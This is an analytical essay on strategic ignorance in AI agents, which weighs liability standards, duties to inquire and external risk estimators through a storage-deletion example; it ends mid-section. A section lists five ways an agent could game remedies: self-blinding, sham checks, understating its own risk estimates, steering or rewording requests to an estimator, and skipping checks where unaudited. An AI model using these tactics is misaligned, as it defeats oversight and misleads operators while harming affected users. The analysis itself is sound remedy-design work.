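# Mandatory risk inquiry and external risk estimators as remedies for strategic ignorance in AI

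## How a rule about awareness rewards not looking

Strategic ignorance is the avoidance of information because having it would bring costs, duties or blame. A manager practises it by asking staff not to put safety worries in writing, and a company does so by never commissioning a test whose result would oblige it to recall a product. Much of the research uses other names, and *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) lists willful ignorance, deliberate ignorance and information avoidance as alternatives. The problem now also arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, moving files or sending messages themselves. A rule that penalises an agent only for damage it knew it was risking gives the agent a reason not to find out about the risks. The same goes for the company that builds it.

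The remedies fall into two broad groups. A duty to inquire obliges the actor to look for risks, and the actor breaches it by not looking, even if no harm follows. Exporters and banks have been subject to versions of this duty for decades. An external estimator is a separate model or body that estimates the risk of an action someone else proposes. How well these remedies can work on AI depends on where the incentive to stay ignorant comes from.

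### Knowledge and recklessness

Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for American criminal statutes, a person acts knowingly if they are aware that the relevant circumstances exist, or are practically certain that their conduct will cause the result. A person acts recklessly if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Recklessness requires awareness only of a risk, but a person who never noticed the risk did not consciously disregard it.

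Courts do not always read recklessness that way, because the word also has an objective meaning, under which the actor's own state of mind matters less. In *Farmer v Brennan*, a 1994 case about prison officials and the safety of inmates, the US Supreme Court chose the subjective meaning. It held that an official is reckless, for the purposes of the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishments, only if the official was aware of a risk of harm and disregarded it.

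An awareness-based standard penalises a harmful act only if the actor knew of the risk. Other liability rules depend on what a reasonable actor would have known, or apply regardless of knowledge. The awareness-based standard is appealing because most people think worse of someone who saw the danger and went ahead than of someone who did not see it, and because penalising harm that nobody could have foreseen seems like punishing bad luck.

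The actor may be an AI agent in training, an agent in deployment, or the developer. In training, a grader deducts from the model's reward, which shapes its later behaviour, if the transcript shows that the model recognised the danger and carried on. In deployment, an operator reads the logs and withdraws permissions from an agent that knowingly did damage. A developer faces a fine or a damages award, based on evidence from emails and test reports.

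None of this requires conscious scheming. *Models of Deliberate Ignorance in Individual Choice*, by Brown and Walasek, defines deliberate ignorance as a conscious choice not to seek or use information that costs almost nothing and could bring large benefits, but it interprets "deliberate" loosely. Many economic models of the subject are "as-if" models, which explain behaviour by the preferences it would satisfy without claiming to describe anyone's thoughts. The behaviour of a trained AI model should be interpreted the same way. If an agent earns more reward in episodes where it skips a check than in episodes where it checks, training will strengthen skipping, whether or not the model has anything resembling a motive. Brown and Walasek also insist that an explanation of ignorance must name the quantity that ignorance increases, which here is reward, or profit, after penalties.

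### Why a lone decision-maker should always look

All of this is odd under the standard theory of rational choice, which has a well-known result that free information never hurts. The statistician I. J. Good proved it in a 1967 note, and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and a 1954 book by Leonard Savage. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why a bettor should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct relative to their evidence. Good answered that a bettor who looks at the extra evidence first expects to do at least as well as one who doesn't.

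Suppose someone owns a set of old storage volumes, the disks on which a cloud service keeps data. Deleting them saves 10, but there is a 10% chance that they are still in use, in which case deleting them also causes a loss of 500. Deleting without checking is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (10 − 500) = −40 on average, so an owner who cannot check will leave the volumes alone and get 0. With a free and perfect check, the owner can delete the volumes only if they are unused, which saves 10 with 90% probability and is worth 9 on average. Since the owner gets 0 without the check, the owner would be willing to pay up to 9 for it.

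The general proof has the same shape. Let f(j, k) be the expected payoff from act j in the cases where the observation turns out as k, multiplied by the probability of that outcome. An agent that chooses blind must settle on one act for all outcomes, so the best it can get is

maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

An agent that looks first can choose the best act for each outcome separately, and gets

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k).

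The second quantity is never smaller than the first, because adding up the best entry for each outcome gives at least as much as adding up the entries for any single act. It is strictly larger whenever no single act is best for every outcome. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare the blind chooser to a government that must impose one tax regime on the United States, and the informed chooser to a government that may pick the best regime for each state. The second government cannot do worse, because it can always choose the first government's regime for every state.

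The result also holds for agents that act, observe and act again, as AI agents usually do. *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves that giving such an agent more observations, in addition to those it already has, never lowers the expected value of acting well from that point on.

So an agent that declines a free look is either irrational or in a situation that the theorem does not cover. The proof assumes that the agent updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the act with the highest expected payoff. It also assumes that the look is free, which Ahmed and Salow stress rules out anything the agent counts as a cost, including time and lost opportunities. Philosophers have found some exotic exceptions. In one of Ahmed and Salow's, a person who glances at an unmarked clock can read it only to within a minute either way, and predictably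 loses money by betting on what the glance supports.

The exception that matters for liability is much more ordinary. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, points out that the proof assumes learning the answer to a question makes no difference to what an act is worth in a given state of the world. In the counterexample, a reader is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and prefers the novel for its suspense. The reader can first look at a plot summary that names the villain, but a sensible reader would refuse because the summary would spoil the book. Schwarz notes that the harm comes from knowing who the villain is, since the novel would be just as enjoyable if the villain were any of the other suspects.

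An awareness-based penalty can leave an agent worse off for having information, as a plot summary can spoil a story for a reader. An agent that deletes volumes that are in use gets a much lower reward if it knows they are in use than if it doesn't, though the act and the state of the disks are the same. In *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues give the intuitive reason why information normally can't hurt, which is that someone who finds it useless can act as though it had never arrived. Under an awareness-based standard, an agent that has read the usage log loses that option, because deleting the volumes brings the lower reward even if the agent ignores what it read.

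Economists usually explain the gain from ignorance by how other people respond to it, since information never has negative value for a single decision-maker (Taneva and Wiseman, 2021, *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*). In Taneva and Wiseman's main example, a small firm bidding for a government contract doubles its payoff, from 1 to 2, by visibly not reading the agency's report on what it needs, because a larger rival then bids less aggressively. Whoever enforces an awareness-based standard also responds to what the agent knows. Taneva and Wiseman mention the antibiotic Ketek as a real case with some of these features. Pharmaceutical executives and regulators declined to learn the detailed results of ongoing trials, and so kept plausible deniability about a drug with links to liver failure. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists others' responses among the ways Good's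 theorem can fail, a point that goes back to the economist Jack Hirshleifer in 1971.

One could reply that the theorem hasn't failed, because it applies only when looking has no downside, and here looking exposes the agent to a penalty. That is a fair description, and perhaps more helpful than saying the theorem failed, because it traces the problem to the rule-maker, who probably discouraged looking without meaning to and can remove the penalty.

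### The storage agent under an awareness-based standard

Suppose an AI agent working for a company now manages the storage volumes and earns 10 for deleting them. There is still a 10% chance that they are in use, but the loss of 500 now falls on another team. A perfect check reduces the agent's payoff by 1. The operator has set a penalty of 200 that applies only to knowing deletion, meaning deletion after the agent has learned that the volumes are in use. The agent has four possible plans. The right-hand column leaves out the penalty because it only moves value from one party to another.

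| Plan | Worth to the agent | Worth to everyone together |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the check and delete | 10 | −40 |
| Check, and delete only if unused | 8 | 8 |
| Check, and delete regardless | −11 | −41 |
| Leave the volumes alone | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets 10 if it skips the check and 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 if it checks. It therefore skips, and the total for everyone is −40 when 8 was available.

Checking loses the agent 2 on average. The check itself takes 1, and one time in ten it finds a problem and the agent must give up a deletion worth 10, an average loss of another 1. Even if the check were free, the agent would expect 9 from checking and 10 from skipping, so a rational agent would turn down free information.

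A heavier penalty does not help either. If it rises from 200 to 20,000, the payoffs for skipping the check and for checking stay at 10 and 8, because an agent that skips never incurs the penalty and an agent that checks avoids it by leaving the volumes alone. If the penalty were only 5, an agent made to check would delete the volumes anyway and incur it, but would still have done better by not looking. No penalty of any size makes checking worthwhile for this agent. The penalty works as intended only on agents that already know about the risk, and it gives all the others a reason not to find out.

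If the agent must run a free check but may choose which one, it will prefer the least accurate one the rules allow. A perfect check leaves it with 9. A check that catches half the cases of live use leaves it with 9.5, because the agent has to hold back less often, and one that catches nothing leaves it with the full 10.

The agent in the example knew there was one chance in ten that the volumes were in use. If it deleted them anyway, it consciously disregarded a substantial risk, so a standard of recklessness would catch it where a standard of knowledge did not. But a recklessness standard can still reward not looking. The 10% figure came from somewhere, say from a record of how often old volumes turn out to be in use, and an agent that faces a penalty for knowing the odds does best never to open the record. A company in the same position doesn't commission the study that would have produced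 the figure. Some suspicion is hard to avoid, though, at least for a capable agent, so a recklessness standard would still catch more cases than a knowledge standard, provided that someone can prove what the agent suspected.

The result also depends on the agent not caring about the other team at all. If it gave their losses 5% of the weight of its own gains, blind deletion would be worth 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 7.5 to it and checking would still be worth 8, so it would check. A little concern for others is enough to change the decision when their losses are this much larger than the agent's gains. The calculations show only that an awareness-based standard rewards an indifferent agent for avoiding information about risk. Experiments are needed to find out whether AI models actually avoid it.

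### People in the same position

People care somewhat about others, yet many decline to look even when nobody threatens a penalty. The classic experiment is in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (Kuang, Dana and Weber, 2007). A participant chooses between $6 and $5 for themselves, and the choice also sets the payment to an anonymous partner. In one version, taking $6 leaves the partner with $1 and taking $5 leaves the partner with $5. In the other, the partner's payments are swapped, so the selfish choice is also the kind one. The two versions are equally likely, and the participant can find out which one applies by clicking a button, at no charge. Grossman and Hua report that 44% chose without finding out, which is surprising given how generous people were in a comparison group that knew the payments from the start.

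Later work has mostly supported this. *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Linh Vu and colleagues of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, found that 40% avoided the information. According to *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by two of the researchers, 55% of people chose generously when they knew the consequences, compared with 39% when they could choose not to know. When the larger sum hurt their partner, 60% of those who stayed ignorant took it, compared with 36% of those who had looked.

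These figures are not quite consistent. If 40% stayed ignorant, the last two rates would put generous choices at about 54% overall, which is hardly a fall. The 39% is close to the share who looked and then gave, so it may leave out people who gave without looking, or the rates may come from different subsets of the studies. The ignorance rate seems more reliable than the size of the drop in generosity. Still, an experiment with 7,978 people in 20 countries, described in Vu and Molho's *Reluctant altruism*, found a gap of 20 percentage points between the same two conditions.

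Some of this ignorance is surely inattention rather than strategy. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which ignorance fell sharply once participants had to choose actively whether to look, and fell further when looking became the default. Across 14 studies the rate of ignorance ran from 16% to 73%, and a few settings, including Norwegian samples, produced no effect. But inattention can't explain all of it. According to Scientific American, people who chose to look went on to give seven percentage points more often than people who had the information from the start, so more generous people seem to be the ones who choose to look. Guilt probably works like the operator's penalty of 200, in that it attaches to knowingly leaving a partner with $1 and a person can escape it by not clicking. Blame from others may work the same way, since Grossman and Hua cite work by Bartling, Engl and Weber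 in which ignorance still gave some protection against blame.

The distinction between inattention and strategy also matters for AI agents. A prompt or a better default is what an agent needs if it skipped a check because nothing prompted it to look, but an agent that skipped the check because it benefits from doing so will try to get around the prompt. A remedy that works well for inattentive agents may therefore do nothing about strategic ones.

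### Five ways of gaming a remedy

Any remedy for strategic ignorance is meant to change the payoffs so that an agent no longer does best by skipping the check. The agent, or the company behind it, then has a reason to look for the easiest way to keep its 10. Gaming a remedy means meeting its letter while defeating its purpose, so each remedy should be tested by whether a capable agent can satisfy it without learning or revealing the risk. There seem to be five main ways to do that, and the storage agent could try all of them.

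1. It can avoid the trigger. Many duties to inquire begin only at a red flag, a warning sign such as recent activity on a volume. An agent that works from a bare list of volume names and never opens the activity log will not meet one. Arranging not to receive such signs is self-blinding.

2. It can make a sham inquiry, which has the form of an inquiry but could not have found the risk. The agent might test whether anyone has used the volumes in the past five minutes, at three in the morning, and record that it checked.

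3. It can shade the estimate. Some remedies put a gate in front of the action, a rule that lets it proceed only if its estimated risk is below a threshold. If the threshold is 5% and the agent supplies the estimate itself, the agent can look at a risk of 10% and report 4%.

4. It can control what an external estimator sees, or exploit the estimator's errors. A request to "remove unused volumes" already contains the conclusion that the estimator is supposed to test. An agent that may resubmit can also reword the request until one version gets through.

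5. It can skip the inquiry where nobody audits. If reviewers read only the logs of large deletions, the agent can check carefully before those and not at all before the small ones. When a small one goes wrong it will look like an honest accident, which is exactly what an awareness-based standard excuses.

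## Choosing the standard of responsibility

The most direct remedy is to change the rule that rewards ignorance. The storage agent skips its check because the penalty of 200 applies only if it deletes knowingly. Whoever wrote that rule could hold the agent responsible on a basis other than knowledge.

There are five main standards to choose from. Actual knowledge, the standard already in place, makes liability depend on whether the actor was aware of the risk. Wilful blindness extends liability to actors who strongly suspected the truth and deliberately avoided confirming it. Reason to know covers actors who had facts from which a reasonable actor would have inferred the risk, whatever they themselves believed. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable actor would, and courts can treat investigating the risk as part of that care. Strict liability makes actors liable for the harm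 they cause, however careful or well informed they were.

### Wilful blindness

American courts have long had a way to deal with defendants who deliberately avoid learning the facts. Its best-known modern statement is in *Global-Tech v SEB* (2011), a US Supreme Court case about deep fryers. SEB, a French company, held an American patent on a fryer whose outside stays cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Pentalpha's chief executive knew that products made for sale outside the United States usually carry no American patent markings. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether its fryer infringed any patents, but didn't mention that it had copied SEB's. The attorney found no problem and said so in a letter, and Pentalpha began selling the fryers to an American company that undercut SEB.

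The Court held that Pentalpha was liable only if it knew that the sales it encouraged infringed a patent. There was no direct evidence that Pentalpha knew of SEB's patent before SEB sued Pentalpha's customer, but it still lost because the Court accepted wilful blindness as a substitute for knowledge. An actor is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The lower court had required only deliberate indifference to a known risk. The Supreme Court found this too weak, because a known risk may be well short of a high probability and indifference involves no active effort to stay ignorant. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement*, the Court had never before held that wilful blindness can substitute for actual knowledge, and the ruling potentially applies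 to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

Pentalpha's patent search was close to a sham inquiry. A qualified attorney did the search and gave a genuine opinion, but Pentalpha had withheld the fact the attorney needed to know where to look. The Court could think of no motive for this other than plausible deniability. An AI agent does much the same thing when it asks a second model to approve the removal of "unused" volumes without saying how it decided they were unused.

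Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that "willful blindness is not knowledge". A company can think infringement quite likely and still conclude that it isn't infringing. Kennedy thought judges should not stretch a statute to cover such a company just because it seems as blameworthy as one that knows. He suggested treating the same facts as evidence of actual knowledge, since people who go out of their way to avoid confirming something often believe it already. Similarly, if an AI agent's logs show that it read every file in a directory except the usage record, a reviewer can reasonably infer that it had some idea of what the record contained.

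The Model Penal Code instead builds the idea into its definition of knowledge. Under the Code, a person knows a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. As Simons (2022) points out, the Code does not require deliberate avoidance, a difference the Supreme Court did not address.

In *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), the legal philosopher Alexander Sarch argues that this clause is both too narrow and too broad. He imagines a courier who thinks there is a 30–40% chance that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately doesn't look. This is plainly wilful ignorance, but the clause doesn't cover it because the probability isn't high. Another courier puts the chance at 60%, has no feasible way of checking and makes no effort to stay ignorant. This courier is merely reckless, but the clause treats them as knowing about the drugs.

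### When ignorance is as bad as knowledge

Courts usually justify the doctrine by saying that wilful ignorance is as culpable as knowledge. In *Equal Culpability and the Scope of the Willful Ignorance Doctrine*, Sarch (2017) accepts this for some cases, such as the head of a car company who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests, turns down an internal investigation and orders staff never to raise the subject again. But Sarch also describes a mother, Patty, who helps her son transport a crate and chooses not to find out whether it holds anything illegal, because she wants to preserve her relationship with him. She wouldn't have helped if she had been certain that it did. Patty has done something wrong, but it seems harsh to treat her exactly like someone who knew.

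Sarch's solution is to treat wilful ignorance as being as culpable as knowledge when it involves "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself" (quoted in Webster, 2021, *How to theorise about the criminal law*). *Knowledge by Any Other Name* breaks the account into steps. The actor foresees a risk in what it plans to do, knows that it could investigate without undue harm, and decides not to. Later it goes ahead, reckless about the same risk. The blame for failing to investigate adds to the blame for the reckless act, and together they can equal the blame for acting with knowledge.

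The storage agent fits these steps fairly well, since it knows the odds and skips an easy check. Under *Global-Tech* it would very probably escape responsibility, since 10% is not a high probability and omitting a check may not count as a deliberate action. Sarch requires only a sufficiently serious suspicion, and suggests that the threshold may depend on the potential harm. With a possible loss of 500 against a gain of 10, a suspicion of 10% could well be enough.

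Sarch (2017), in *Beyond Willful Ignorance*, argues that repeated reckless ignorance should sometimes count as knowledge too. The argument targets lawyers and accountants who keep remaining ignorant of their clients' frauds without ever quite deciding to. That pattern seems to describe an AI agent that skips the same check in thousands of deletions better than a single decision to stay ignorant does.

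### The actor who never suspected anything

Even Sarch's version of wilful ignorance requires suspicion. A dinner host who dislikes a guest with a seafood allergy might, without realising it, let themselves forget that the salad dressing could contain seafood, and never check the label. Some philosophers would call this wilful ignorance, but Sarch treats it as negligence, because ignorance must be at least as bad as recklessness to substitute for knowledge, and recklessness requires awareness of the risk.

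A capable agent can escape this standard by never forming the suspicion. If it has blinded itself to the usage records, it is not aware of a high probability that the relevant fact is true, and it has no particular suspicion to avoid confirming. Its developer can arrange this without telling it to ignore anything, by assigning one agent to read users' complaints and another to delete disks. Sarch's partial answer for companies is that the law may attribute the missing knowledge to the company itself if employees culpably keep others in the organisation ignorant. This would cover a developer whose staff divided the work to keep the agents ignorant, but not one whose training process happened to favour agents that form fewer suspicions, since nobody there intended to keep anyone ignorant.

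Proof is also harder with AI. Pentalpha's chief executive had to testify about why the attorney wasn't told about the copying. With a model, the best evidence of what it suspected is usually its written reasoning, and a developer who penalises expressions of worry there may simply get fewer of them.

### Reason to know

A reason-to-know standard removes the need to prove suspicion. A reviewer looks at the facts that were available and decides whether they would have told a reasonable actor of the risk. Suppose the storage agent deletes without checking and the volumes turn out to be in use. With probability r, the reviewer finds that the agent had reason to know and imposes the penalty of 200. Skipping the check is now worth

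10 − 0.1 × 200 × r = 10 − 20r,

and checking is still worth 8. The agent checks if r is greater than 0.1, so the reviewer needs to catch only a little more than one case in ten.

A heavier penalty also helps under this standard, though it did not under the awareness-based one. If the penalty is 2,000, the agent checks whenever r exceeds 0.01. An operator who finds investigations expensive can therefore investigate less often and penalise more heavily. But reviewers make mistakes, which limits how heavy the penalty can usefully be. If an agent that ran a decent check and missed something still faces some chance of a 2,000 penalty, it may stop deleting anything.

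The standard's effect depends on which facts count as available. If only the facts the agent already has count, it can push r towards zero by self-blinding. It gains nothing by declining to run a command if anything it could have found with that one command also counts. The same ambiguity arises in American export rules, which treat reason to know as a form of knowledge. On the broader reading, the standard is already close to a duty to inquire, though it applies only after something has gone wrong.

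### Four kinds of negligence

Economists have worked out more exactly when a liability rule makes people learn about the risks they create. Shavell (1992) gives the main analysis in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, restate it with four versions of negligence, which differ in what the law expects an actor to know.

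- Under complete negligence, the duty of care includes an obligation to become informed. An actor that fails to do so is negligent however careful it was otherwise.
- Under conditional negligence, the law expects the care of an informed actor if becoming informed was worth the cost to society. If it wasn't, the law expects the best care an uninformed actor could have chosen.
- Under unconditional negligence, the law always expects the care of an informed actor, even if becoming informed was not worth the cost.
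- Under actual-information negligence, the law expects the care that was appropriate given what the actor really knew.

An example shows how much these differences matter. Suppose a company has to move a batch of files for a customer and has a 10% chance of losing them. A backup costs 4 and cuts that chance to 5%. The files are equally likely to be spare copies, whose loss would cost the customer 20, or originals, whose loss would cost 100.

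A company that doesn't know whether it is moving originals or copies should skip the backup, because it would spend 4 to prevent an average loss of 0.05 × 60 = 3. The expected cost of the move is then 0.1 × 60 = 6. A company that finds out can back up only the originals. Its expected cost is 2 for copies and 4 + 5 = 9 for originals, an average of 5.5. Finding out therefore saves the company and customer a combined 0.5, and an ideal rule would make the company find out whenever doing so costs less than that. The table gives the most that the company itself would pay to find out.

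| Rule | Company's cost if it doesn't find out | Average cost if it finds out | Most it would pay to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete negligence | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Conditional negligence, where finding out is worth the cost | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Unconditional negligence | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Actual-information negligence | 0 | 2 | Nothing (finding out loses it 2) |

Under actual-information negligence, a company that doesn't know whether the files are originals meets its legal duty without making a backup, and the customer bears any loss. If the company learns that they are originals, it has to spend 4 on a backup. The files are originals half the time, so finding out costs the company 2 on average, even though it would leave the two parties better off overall. Of the negligence rules, this one most resembles an awareness-based standard, and Shavell found that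 it gives people too little incentive to learn about risks.

Unconditional negligence has the opposite fault. Shavell concluded that it leads to too much investigation. An ignorant company's cheapest option is to back up everything for 4, because without the backup it would be liable for botched originals at an average cost of 5. A company that finds out spends only 2 on average and is not liable for accidents that happen despite the backup. The ignorant company would therefore pay up to 2 for information worth 0.5.

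In Shavell's analysis, strict liability, conditional negligence and complete negligence all lead to the right amount of inquiry. In the example, complete negligence does so only if courts require an inquiry exactly when it costs less than 0.5. Without that limit, the company would pay up to 4 for an inquiry.

Too much checking is perhaps the smaller problem with AI agents, since their checks are often inexpensive. But courts need a lot of information to apply the better rules. Under conditional negligence, they have to estimate what the information would have cost the actor and what it would have been worth. Under complete negligence, as Bajtelsmit and Thistle note, they have to decide whether the actor really was informed. A company therefore gains by producing convincing evidence that it looked, and the cheapest way to do that is a sham inquiry.

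The actual-information rule can also work. If a backup cost 2 instead of 4, an ignorant company would have to back up everything, and finding out would save it half of those backups. The rule can work for the storage agent as well. An agent that believes there is a 10% chance of live use should leave the volumes alone unless it checks, because deleting them blind is worth −40 to everyone. Blind deletion is therefore negligent, and the agent will check if it has to pay the full 500 when the volumes are in use.

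Now suppose the chance of live use is 1%. Deleting without checking is worth 10 − 5 = 5 to everyone, so an uninformed agent can reasonably do it and isn't negligent. The agent gets 10 if it skips the check and 9.9 − 1 = 8.9 if it checks, so it skips the check, even though checking would be worth 8.9 to everyone. The rule fails when the agent's own information makes the risk look small enough to take, which gives the agent a reason to avoid learning anything that would make the risk look larger.

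### Strict liability and the ability to pay

Strict liability avoids questions about what the actor knew or should have known. If the storage agent must pay the full 500 whenever it deletes live volumes, skipping the check is worth −40 to it and checking is worth 8. Its payoffs then match the total value of its actions to everyone, so it has a reason to check whether or not it cares about the other team. A sham check doesn't help the agent, because it would still pay for any live volumes it deleted.

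However, the agent has to be able to pay. If the most anyone can make it pay is L, skipping the check is worth 10 − 0.1L, and the agent checks only if L is greater than 20. That is just 4% of the possible loss, but the threshold is this low only because the risk is fairly high and the check is fairly cheap. In general, L must exceed the gain from the action plus the ratio of the check's cost to the probability of harm. Here that is 10 + 1/0.1 = 20.

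For rare catastrophes, the threshold is much higher. Suppose there is one chance in 10,000 of a loss of 1,000,000. Checking at a cost of 1 is worthwhile, since the expected loss is 100, but L must exceed 10 + 10,000 = 10,010. A company with assets of 5,000 expects to lose only 0.5 to liability if it skips the check, so it would rather skip it. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), a survey of accident law, covers the problem and compares liability with regulation and corrective taxes. For the largest AI risks, the possible harm may exceed the assets of any company, so we can't rely on strict liability alone to make a developer look for those risks.

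An AI agent acting on its own account might have nothing to lose. Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026) recounts that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed letting AI agents own and manage corporations and bear responsibility for them. The historian Yuval Noah Harari replied by asking what anyone could do to an entity with no money to lose and no body to imprison. If L is zero, the storage agent gets 10 for deleting without checking, regardless of the law.

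Strict liability is easier to impose on a model in training than on a company in court, because a company can go bankrupt before it pays for all the harm it caused, while a grader can deduct any amount of reward. But the grader can deduct reward only for harms that it observes. A loss that happens once in 10,000 deletions may never occur in training, and an agent that can conceal the damage avoids the deduction.

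### How insurance changes the decision

Companies usually insure against liability, which can reduce their incentive to find out about risks. Bajtelsmit and Thistle cite research that found only thirteen cases in twenty-five years in which outside company directors had paid damages from their own pockets. In their model, an injurer that dislikes risk and has no insurance always gains from free information under strict liability or complete negligence, but may not gain once fairly priced insurance is available.

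The file-moving example shows why. Under strict liability, an insured company that doesn't know what it is moving pays a premium of 6, with no further uncertainty. If it finds out first, it pays 2 to move spare copies or 9 to move originals, including the price of a backup and a premium of 5. The average is 5.5, which saves 0.5, but the company must accept a gamble between 2 and 9 to get that saving. A company that dislikes risk enough will prefer to pay 6 for certain. Bajtelsmit and Thistle call this gamble classification risk, and show that information has zero or negative private value when the cost of bearing the gamble exceeds the saving.

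A better insurance policy can fix this. In the example, the insurer would charge everyone 5.5 and give a rebate of 4 to a company that discovers originals and backs them up. The company then pays 5.5 whatever it finds, so it gets the saving without the risk. To discourage companies from claiming ignorance and skipping the backup, the policy covers only the smaller loss of 20 if they do. The insurer must be able to verify what the company learned and what it did about it. AI developers might find such a policy hard to obtain, because insurers would have to judge tests they may not understand.

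The effect also depends on how much the company dislikes risk. A large developer with many products can probably treat the gamble as a minor cost, but a small firm using someone else's agent may not be able to. Bajtelsmit and Thistle found that under conditional negligence, information never has negative private value, even with insurance. If it would be better for nobody to acquire the information, that rule requires only the care of an uninformed actor, so acquiring it makes no difference.

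### Why forced disclosure can reduce testing

Disclosure rules also interact with liability. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that requiring companies to tell the public about the dangers they learn of reduces their incentive to learn of them.

In their model, firms can pay to find out how much harm their products cause. When disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes a good result and withholds a bad one. Buyers only partly distrust a silent firm, because they can't tell whether it found a bad result or never tested its product. Testing is attractive because a good result raises sales and the firm can withhold a bad one.

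Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that gets a bad result has to publish it and loses sales. Silence also becomes less damaging, since buyers can take it to mean that the firm doesn't know the risk. Both changes make testing less valuable compared with staying ignorant. A firm that knows the risk can still set a better price, but fewer firms find testing worth the cost. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better overall, depending on whether the extra good news under voluntary disclosure outweighs the bad news that firms suppress.

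The result also holds under negligence. In the model, firms take the care the law requires and so never pay for harm, so buyers bear the losses and worry about them. The result disappears under strict liability because buyers expect full compensation. News about the risk then doesn't affect their demand, and a firm tests as much under one disclosure rule as under the other. This holds only if buyers can collect compensation, so the problem would return if a catastrophe bankrupted the developer.

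Polinsky and Shavell add that mandatory disclosure would clearly be desirable if the government could perfectly regulate testing itself. In practice, regulation leaves gaps. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for heavier riders. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for thirty minutes, but don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic. If a rule made AI developers publish every dangerous capability they found but let them decide what to look for, they would have one more reason not to look. A duty to disclose therefore works much better alongside a duty to test, or strict liability for a developer that can pay damages.

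### Judging AI by objective standards

AI systems add a further difficulty because it is unclear what it means for one to know something. *Law-Following AI* (2025) points out that AI agents can increasingly do things that would be illegal if a human did them. Many crimes, however, require knowledge or intent. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that current AI programs have no intentions in the human sense, so a law that depends on intention might give their users immunity. They propose objective standards instead. The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human's liability would depend on purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to exercise reasonable care.

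Ayres and Balkin mainly argue that the law's reasons for using subjective standards don't apply to AI programs. In American law, a newspaper that defames a public figure is liable only if it knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, because a stricter rule would deter legitimate criticism. The Supreme Court gave a similar reason in *Counterman v Colorado*, a case about online threats. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear of a lawsuit. They also consider the interests of listeners, but point out that courts do not excuse a human's deliberate lies because an audience might want to hear them.

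One could object that the program's developer can be scared off even if the program can't. Ayres and Balkin partly answer this by calling for a negligence standard that adapts as the technology changes and doesn't chill useful innovation. They also argue that nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Under an awareness-based standard, a company could get that lighter duty by handing the deletion of disks to software that has no awareness.

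If a language model falsely accuses a real person of crimes, Ayres and Balkin would compare the model to a defectively designed product, where others might compare it to a careless journalist. Under their proposal, its designers would have a duty to test thoroughly for such risks, filter harmful output and keep updating the system as new problems appear. A developer that had never tested for invented accusations could not defend itself by saying it didn't know the model made them.

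In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) prefer a test based on several factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional. They cite experiments in which autonomous agents persisted in their goals and formed their own strategies, and they think the law can account for this without making AI systems legal persons. Such a test may describe capable agents better than the claim that they have no intentions. But it looks weaker as a remedy for strategic ignorance, because a company whose liability depends on evidence of its model's goals has a reason not to collect that evidence.

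The most serious objection to an objective standard is that nobody has defined what a "reasonable" AI would have known. Courts can compare a driver with other drivers because people have broadly similar eyes, memories and reaction times. An AI agent might read a million lines of usage logs in the time a human administrator takes to open one file, so comparing it with the human would excuse ignorance that it could have cured with almost no effort. A standard based on the best available model would change every few months, and cheaper models could never meet it. It is also unclear whether a warning about an obscure storage system was "available" to a model when it deleted the disks if the warning was in its training data.

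The objection is weaker for companies. Ayres and Balkin apply the standard of reasonableness to designers and users, and courts already judge whether a design is defective by weighing the product's risks against its usefulness. Courts can decide whether a developer should have tested for something without deciding what a reasonable model would have believed. Some difficulty remains, because judges may look to what other developers do, and if none of them tests for a risk, not testing can seem reasonable.

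An operator can avoid having to judge what is "reasonable" for an AI agent by specifying in advance which check applies to an action. For example, after an agent deletes storage volumes, a reviewer can run the standard usage check on the records from just before the deletion. If the check shows that the volumes were in use, the agent had reason to know, whether or not it looked. This works for routine actions with familiar checks. For a new kind of action, nobody will have specified a check, so the reviewer must guess what a sensible agent would have thought to look for.

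## Tying the duty to warning signs, as export law does

An operator can name the right check for a routine deletion, but not for everything an AI agent might do. American export control officials likewise can't list in advance what an exporter should find out about every sale, so they make the duty to inquire depend on red flags. An exporter can normally take a customer's word, but if something looks wrong, it has to find out more before shipping.

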